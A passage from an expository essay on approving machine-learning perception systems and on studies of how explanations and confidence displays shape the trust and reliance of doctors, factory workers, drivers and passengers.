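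Developers can also collect results without putting anyone at risk by running the system in the background while another system or a person does the work. Suppose 500 aircraft carry the landing aid and each lands four times a day, with the pilots using their existing instruments. The fleet would complete 300,000 landings in 150 days, and the developer could compare the aid's outputs with the aircraft's known positions. That could be enough to establish a limit of 1 in 100,000, if the landings vary enough to count as independent.

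For one in a billion, the same fleet would need more than 4,000 years. Each change to the network could also restart the count, and a fleet that flies mainly in Europe would provide little evidence about runways elsewhere. Results alone are therefore a good basis for approving a system when errors are fairly common or not catastrophic. They are much less useful for judging whether past results will carry over to a new airport, and a faithful explanation might help with that judgment.

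### Enclosing the network in a simpler system

The other alternative is to assume that the network will sometimes fail and prevent its failures from causing harm. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, combine a car's machine learning software with a simpler safety layer that engineers can verify. The safety layer finds obstacles in laser scans with a classical algorithm. Under stated conditions, the algorithm is guaranteed to detect any obstacle at distance $x$ whose height $y$ satisfies

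$$y \geq kx + b,$$

where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. With invented values of 0.01 for $k$ and 0.2 metres for $b$, the guarantee would cover obstacles at least 0.7 metres high at a distance of 50 metres. It would cover a person lying on the road, 0.3 metres high, only within 10 metres. Engineers can use the formula to calculate a speed at which the car can still stop in time.

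In an earlier version, the safety layer stopped the car completely whenever the network missed a dangerous obstacle. In the new design, the safety layer first reports to the machine learning software which safety limits the planned action would break and requests a new plan. The car carries out a plan only if it passes the safety layer's check. If the second plan also fails, the safety layer takes its own safe action.

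The proof that the chosen action is always safe is short, because each of the three possible actions either has passed the check or is safe by assumption. The proof assumes that the check never accepts an unsafe action, that the safety layer always has a safe action available, and that the car stays within the conditions for which engineers verified the layer. An authority would have to examine these assumptions but wouldn't need an explanation of the network.

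Bansal and colleagues also let the safety layer use some of the network's outputs, such as the position of the lane, which safety standards normally forbid. They derive conditions for this from a diagram of which functions depend on which. Two functions count as independent if neither receives information from the other, directly or through other functions. But lane detection and obstacle detection may use the same sensor, and glare or dirt on it could make both fail at once. An authority would therefore need to know how often the two fail together, as with any other monitor.

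This approach is the most convincing of the three for collisions with large obstacles, because the safety layer doesn't have to classify them. The earlier version's guarantee covered only whether something was there, not whether it was a cyclist or a pedestrian, so it didn't protect against errors caused by a wrong label.

Relying on a safety layer is also harder when no simple system can do the critical part of the task. A landing aid that places the aircraft 50 metres to one side of its true position could be dangerous, and a safety layer would need another source of position to detect the error. If that source were accurate enough to catch every dangerous error, the aircraft would hardly need the camera. A rougher source could catch large errors, such as the wrong runway, but the network's own checks would have to catch the smaller ones.

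## What explanations and confidence displays do to users' trust

After an authority has approved a system, its users must still decide whether to act on each output. Developers hope that explanations and self-assessments will help users follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Researchers have tested this on factory workers, doctors, drivers and passengers, with partly conflicting results.

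### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Trust in Automation* (John Lee and Katrina See, 2004) defined trust as an attitude, and many later researchers have adopted its wording. Omeiza and Kunze apply the same idea to self-driving cars in *2.8 Explainability*. People who trust a car believe it will help them achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed.

Trustworthiness is a property of the system. A landing aid that finds the runway on 999 of 1,000 approaches is trustworthy to that extent, whatever pilots think of it. Reliance is the user's behaviour, such as a pilot steering where the aid points.

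Trust and reliance don't always go together. A passenger in a car without a steering wheel relies on it completely, even if the ride is terrifying. A radiologist may trust a system and still check every image because the hospital requires it. Lee and See held that trust guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it. Israelsen similarly argues in the 2017 survey of assurances that information from a system can change a user's trust but can't force them to act a certain way.

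Lee and See also described two ways trust can fit a system. Trust is calibrated if its level matches what the system can do, and it has good resolution if it rises and falls with the system's capability. A doctor who expects a system to be right nine times in ten may have perfectly calibrated trust and still not know which output in ten to overrule. Users therefore need resolution to rely appropriately on single outputs, much as confidence scores need sharpness to be useful.

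### What has to be true

The argument that explanations and confidence scores lead to appropriate reliance has four premises:

1. Users notice the information.
2. They understand it.
3. It lets them tell right outputs from wrong ones.
4. They have the time and the means to act on it.

If any of these is false, the information won't improve users' decisions, though it may still change how they feel about the system.

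### More trust without better decisions

Suppose a system labels 1,000 X-rays as healthy or ill and gets 800 of them right. Its developer tries out two explanations on doctors, with these invented results:

| | No explanation | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating, from 1 to 7 | 4.6 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Right outputs followed, of 800 | 640 | 680 | 680 |
| Wrong outputs followed, of 200 | 120 | 160 | 80 |
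| All outputs followed | 760 | 840 | 760 |
| Correct final diagnoses | 720 | 720 | 800 |

With explanation A, the doctors follow 40 more right outputs and 40 more wrong ones. Their trust rises, but the number of correct diagnoses stays at 720. Explanation B is far more useful, yet a developer who measured only trust would choose A.

If there are only two possible answers, so that overruling a wrong output always gives the right one, the joint accuracy of the system and its users is

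$$A = a\,r + (1-a)(1-w),$$

where $a$ is the share of outputs that are right, $r$ the share of right outputs that users follow and $w$ the share of wrong outputs that they follow. When $a$ is 0.8, a gain of one percentage point in $r$ makes up for a rise of four points in $w$.

Joint accuracy can therefore rise even if users have not learned to spot errors. If a friendly voice made the doctors follow 5 percentage points more of both the correct and the incorrect outputs, they would gain 40 correct diagnoses and lose 10. Researchers have to report $r$ and $w$ separately to show whether an explanation satisfies the third premise.

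Many studies don't show whether users' trust is deserved. Of the seven studies of medical imaging covered in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, four found that explanations were associated with more trust, two found little or no effect, and one was unclear. In one of the seven, 70% of pathologists agreed that explanations had increased their trust, but such answers describe only an attitude. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* did measure decisions, but all the advice in the experiment was correct, so anyone who followed it blindly would have got a perfect score.

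### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, ran two randomised experiments that distinguished right outputs from wrong ones. In the first, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected images of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective. All the workers saw a score for each board from 0 to 100, where a score below 90 suggested a defect. A randomly chosen group also saw a heat map of where the board differed from a faultless one.

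In the second experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one. Again, everyone saw a score, and some also saw a heat map. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the share of defective or diseased cases judged correctly and the share of sound cases judged correctly.

| | Right outputs followed | Wrong outputs overruled | Balanced accuracy |
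|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, score only | 93.5% | 86.4% | 88.6% |
| Factory workers, score and heat map | 98.6% | 96.9% | 96.3% |
| Radiologists, score only | 72.4% | 57.7% | 79.1% |
| Radiologists, score and heat map | 82.1% | 50.8% | 83.8% |

As the argument predicts, factory workers who saw heat maps followed more correct outputs and overruled more wrong ones. They still needed only about five seconds per board.

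The radiologists with heat maps also followed more of the correct outputs, but they overruled fewer of the wrong ones, which looks more like explanation A. Their accuracy improved because they raised fewer false alarms. The published figures imply that they saw lesions in about 23% of the healthy images, compared with 32% for colleagues without heat maps. Each group found 90.4% of the diseased cases.

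Senoner and colleagues expected heat maps to help people both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, but only the factory results support both predictions. Even there, the evidence on wrong outputs is thin. The AI's accuracy figures imply that it made just five errors on the circuit boards and five on the X-rays. The percentages for wrong outputs therefore depend on how people reacted to five images in each study, and one obvious mistake among them could shift the result considerably. The lower rate for radiologists with heat maps may be due to chance.

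### A heat map that should have given the model away

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heat maps would warn clinicians about a model that relied on the wrong features. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how they deliberately trained biased models, including one that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat maps marked bones instead of lungs, because low bone density is a sign of age.

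In the experiment, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and chest X-rays. They judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. Without a model's help, their accuracy was 73.0%. Each then saw six cases with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a biased one. About half of the clinicians also got heat maps. The table shows changes in accuracy from 73.0%, in percentage points.

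| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, heat maps improved clinicians' accuracy by 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. Heat maps could therefore recover more than half of the accuracy lost to the biased models, or make the loss slightly worse. Even with heat maps, clinicians using these models did much worse than clinicians without any AI.

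The heat maps seem to have been faithful enough. A developer looking for shortcuts in the model would probably have questioned a pneumonia detector that marks bones. But the clinicians were trying to diagnose a patient, and each saw only three biased predictions. In Jabbour's view, a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. So even medically trained users can fail to understand a faithful heat map.

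### Boxes, comparison images and familiar reasoning

In 2022, researchers at Johns Hopkins University and partner institutions compared two kinds of explanation with 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists. Each physician diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Some physicians saw boxes around the suspicious parts of the image, while others saw a typical example of the suggested diagnosis next to the patient's X-ray, much as a prototype network would present it. Radiologists on the research team made both kinds of explanation, so the experiment compares formats and does not measure faithfulness.

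When the advice was right, the physicians who saw it with boxes gave the correct diagnosis in 92.8% of cases, compared with 85.3% for those who saw it with comparison images. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The physicians also spent less time on advice with boxes, about 19 seconds instead of 23.

The study's measure of "simple trust", meaning reliance without verification, combined agreement and speed. Simple trust was higher with boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong. Yet physicians in the two groups rated the advice as about equally useful, so a questionnaire would not have detected the effect.

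Across all cases, physicians who saw boxes were right about 76% of the time, and those who saw comparison images about 71%. The advice itself was right in 75% of cases, so even with the better format, physicians did only about as well as if they had accepted all of it. No group received advice without an explanation, so the results don't show whether boxes are better than no explanation.

The rib fracture was the hardest case for physicians who got the right advice. Of those shown a box around the fracture, 64% diagnosed it correctly, compared with 46% of those shown another patient's fracture for comparison. A plausible reason is that the box shows doctors which rib to look at again, and the comparison image doesn't.

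The explanation people like best isn't always the one that exposes mistakes. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists tried several kinds of explanation from a system that assesses how far a cancer has spread. In interviews, they expressed most trust in the one closest to their own clinical reasoning. Another kind let them check individual lesions, and their confidence fell when this revealed errors. Trust that falls when errors appear is better placed, but interviews can't show how many errors the radiologists would catch in practice.

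*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* provides weak evidence that doctors trust explanations that repeat their own reasons. When clinicians and the AI agreed on the diagnosis, the correlation between trust and the overlap in their reasons was only 0.087, which suggests that doctors' trust in that system depended almost entirely on other things.

### Showing confidence or showing reasons

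Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy compared confidence scores with explanations in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020). With a model's help, participants guessed whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year from facts such as age, education and occupation. When they saw the model's confidence score, they followed its high-confidence predictions more often than its low-confidence ones. A chart of how much each fact had contributed to the prediction had no such effect.

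Confidence scores thus improved the participants' trust but not their final accuracy. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy suggest that the participants had too little information that the model lacked. A confidence score can only help people decide when to use their own judgment, which raises accuracy only if they do better than the system on those cases. Suppose a system gives 80 outputs a score of 0.95 and 20 outputs a score of 0.60, and both scores are calibrated. It gets 76 and 12 right, for a total of 88. If users take over the 20 uncertain cases and get 55% of them right, the total falls to 87. If they get 80% right, perhaps by walking up to the object and looking, it rises to 92.

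In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Gagan Bansal, Tongshuang Wu and colleagues (2021) added explanations to confidence scores in tasks such as judging whether a review was positive. The explanations did not noticeably improve accuracy over confidence scores alone, but they made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was correct.

Neither of these experiments used images. Physicians in the Johns Hopkins experiment saw a confidence level between 65% and 94%, but the researchers had chosen the number at random, so advice labeled 94% was no more likely to be right than advice labeled 65%. The experiment therefore can't show whether calibrated scores help doctors, but it does suggest that people with different training interpret the same number differently. When the advice was correct, boxes worked better than comparison images for non-radiologists only if the stated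 confidence was high, and for radiologists only if it was low. The researchers think that non-specialists may be especially easy to sway with a precise box and a high number.

### Drivers who can take over

Drivers have to notice a confidence display while watching the road and act on it within seconds. Tove Helldin and colleagues tested a display of the automation's uncertainty with 59 drivers in a simulator for *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs for Supporting Trust Calibration in Autonomous Driving* (2013). Drivers who saw the display took control faster when they needed to, but they spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the automation less than drivers without the display.

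Alexander Kunze and colleagues showed drivers the car's uncertainty as an animated heartbeat. This helped the drivers calibrate their trust and made them more aware of the situation, according to *A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024). In a further experiment, Kunze's team moved the information to the edge of the driver's vision, which lowered workload and improved takeovers.

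These results are more encouraging than most of those for explanations. A driver who sees the uncertainty rise can check the road without knowing the cause. But the researchers controlled the uncertainty in these tests. A real detector gives no score to a pedestrian it has missed, so a calm heartbeat could reassure the driver when they most need to check the road.

### Passengers who can't

Omeiza and colleagues studied passengers who had no control over the car. In a virtual-reality driving simulator, 39 participants each took three automated rides of about four minutes, during which the car announced what it saw and why it acted. On one ride the announcements were vague, calling every moving thing except pedestrians a "vehicle" and a red light a "traffic sign". On the other two they were specific enough to expose mistakes, such as calling a pedestrian a cyclist. One of 22 announcements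 was wrong on the second ride and 12 of 24 on the third. The researchers put mistakes only in the announcements, so the car drove correctly throughout.

| Announcements | Felt safety (1 to 7) | Anxiety (1 to 7) | Wish to take over (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Specific, 5% wrong | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 |
| Specific, 50% wrong | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 |

Anxiety was significantly higher on the ride with many mistakes than on either of the others. People felt about equally safe with vague announcements and with specific ones that were nearly always right, so the results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that vague explanations made people feel less safe. The two rides with specific announcements also didn't differ significantly in how much people wanted to take over.

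An earlier report, *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2023), found that specific announcements increased passengers' wish to take over compared with vague ones. It appears to describe the same 39 people on two of the three rides, so it doesn't count as a second confirmation.

One passenger said they couldn't look at the buildings because the wrong announcements made them feel they had to check that the car was making the right decision. Another was slightly anxious but still felt safe. Passengers pressed a button to express unease about five times on the ride with many mistakes, compared with about twice on the others. The button had no effect on the car, so the fourth premise did not hold, and passengers had no way to act on the information about errors.

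The passengers' anxiety wasn't unreasonable. They couldn't know that the wrong labels were harmless in the simulator, and a real car that mislabels half the objects it detects may well also mispredict how those objects will move, as the test car did before the Tempe crash. The vague announcements would have hidden such a problem. But the experiment had no vague ride with a stated error rate of 50%, so it can't separate the effect of vague wording from the effect of fewer audible mistakes.

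The content of an explanation matters as well as its detail. Omeiza and Kunze describe another study in which different groups heard why the car had acted, why it hadn't done something else, what would have changed its decision, or simply what it was doing. Only the group that heard why it hadn't done something else made more positive comments about trust afterwards. That group also did best on tasks testing their knowledge of the car's behaviour, except after near misses. If the result holds up, this trust is better than the kind a soothing voice would produce, because it came with a better understanding of the car.

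### Why the results differ

The effect of an explanation depends a good deal on whether users can check the output for themselves. A worker can look at the spot a heatmap highlights on a circuit board and see that a component is missing, but a radiologist who looks at a highlighted spot on a lung image may still find the answer ambiguous. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this idea with mazes. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze without help. When checking was still hard work, people tended to skip it.

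The effect of expertise is less predictable. Senoner and colleagues repeated the circuit-board task with untrained people recruited online, who gained 6.3 percentage points from heat maps, almost as much as the factory workers' 7.7. Seeing a gap where a component should be apparently takes little training. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans first alone, then with an AI's prediction, and finally with a heat map added. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, but the further rise to 88.5% with the heat map wasn't statistically significant. If anything, the order favoured the heat map, since the neurosurgeons were doing the task for the third time when they saw it.

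Time pressure can rule out some explanations. A sentence like "stopping because cyclist stopped on my lane" takes about three seconds to say. A car at 48 km/h covers 40 metres in that time, so EASA has good reason not to expect explanations at such moments. The factory workers also decided quickly, but each had a still image, and the next board came only after they had decided.

The experiments also differ in how often the AI was wrong, which may explain more of the conflict than any feature of the explanations. The AI was wrong on 2.5% of the circuit boards, 10% of Senoner's X-rays and 25% of the Johns Hopkins cases. In Jabbour's experiment, half of the predictions came from biased models. By the formula for joint accuracy, a display that makes people follow the AI more will look helpful on the circuit boards and harmful where most outputs are wrong. To compare displays across studies, researchers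 therefore need separate rates for right and wrong outputs, and enough wrong outputs to estimate them. The studies also vary in quality. The review with the neurosurgeons rated only eight of its studies, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias.

### Whether to aim for more trust

Some developers say they want users to trust their systems more. Gadd, De Martini and colleagues (2020), in *Sense-Assess-eXplain (SAX)*, write that explanations will benefit users by building their trust in autonomous systems. In their example, heavy rain makes a car worse at locating itself from camera images, so it switches to radar and slows down. The driver hears that the car has slowed because of heavy rain and a slippery surface, while a developer or auditor hears that camera performance dropped by 5%.

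Both statements are true, and the driver's version is easier to understand. But it leaves out that the car's perception had got worse, the one fact that bears on whether to rely on the car. Such an explanation can raise trust without containing anything false. Even an explanation that conveys no helpful information may do so. Omeiza and colleagues cite earlier research in which these placebo explanations had positive effects on people.

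The argument for raising users' trust is that too little trust also does harm. In the invented example, doctors without an explanation made 720 correct diagnoses, while the system alone would have made 800, so patients would be better off if somebody persuaded the doctors to follow every output.

However, persuasion of that kind can keep doctors following the system after it becomes less accurate. Suppose a hospital installs a new scanner and the system's accuracy falls to 60%. Doctors who follow every output would make 600 correct diagnoses in 1,000. Doctors who follow 85% of right outputs and 40% of wrong ones, as with explanation B, would make 750. Better-placed trust therefore helps protect patients even before anyone notices that accuracy has fallen.

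The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that more trust is a poor aim in itself, because people should trust what is trustworthy and not what isn't. This seems right for perception systems, but it doesn't require telling everyone every detail. A passenger who can't intervene gains little from hearing that the car has mistaken a van for a bus. But before deciding to get in, the same passenger has a strong interest in knowing how often the car makes dangerous errors. A developer can therefore omit details like the mistaken van during the ride, as long as it discloses the rate of dangerous errors beforehand.

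The way a developer chooses between displays will show which aim it has. Helldin's uncertainty display made drivers take over faster, but a company that judged its displays by trust ratings would have dropped it because it also made drivers trust the automation less.
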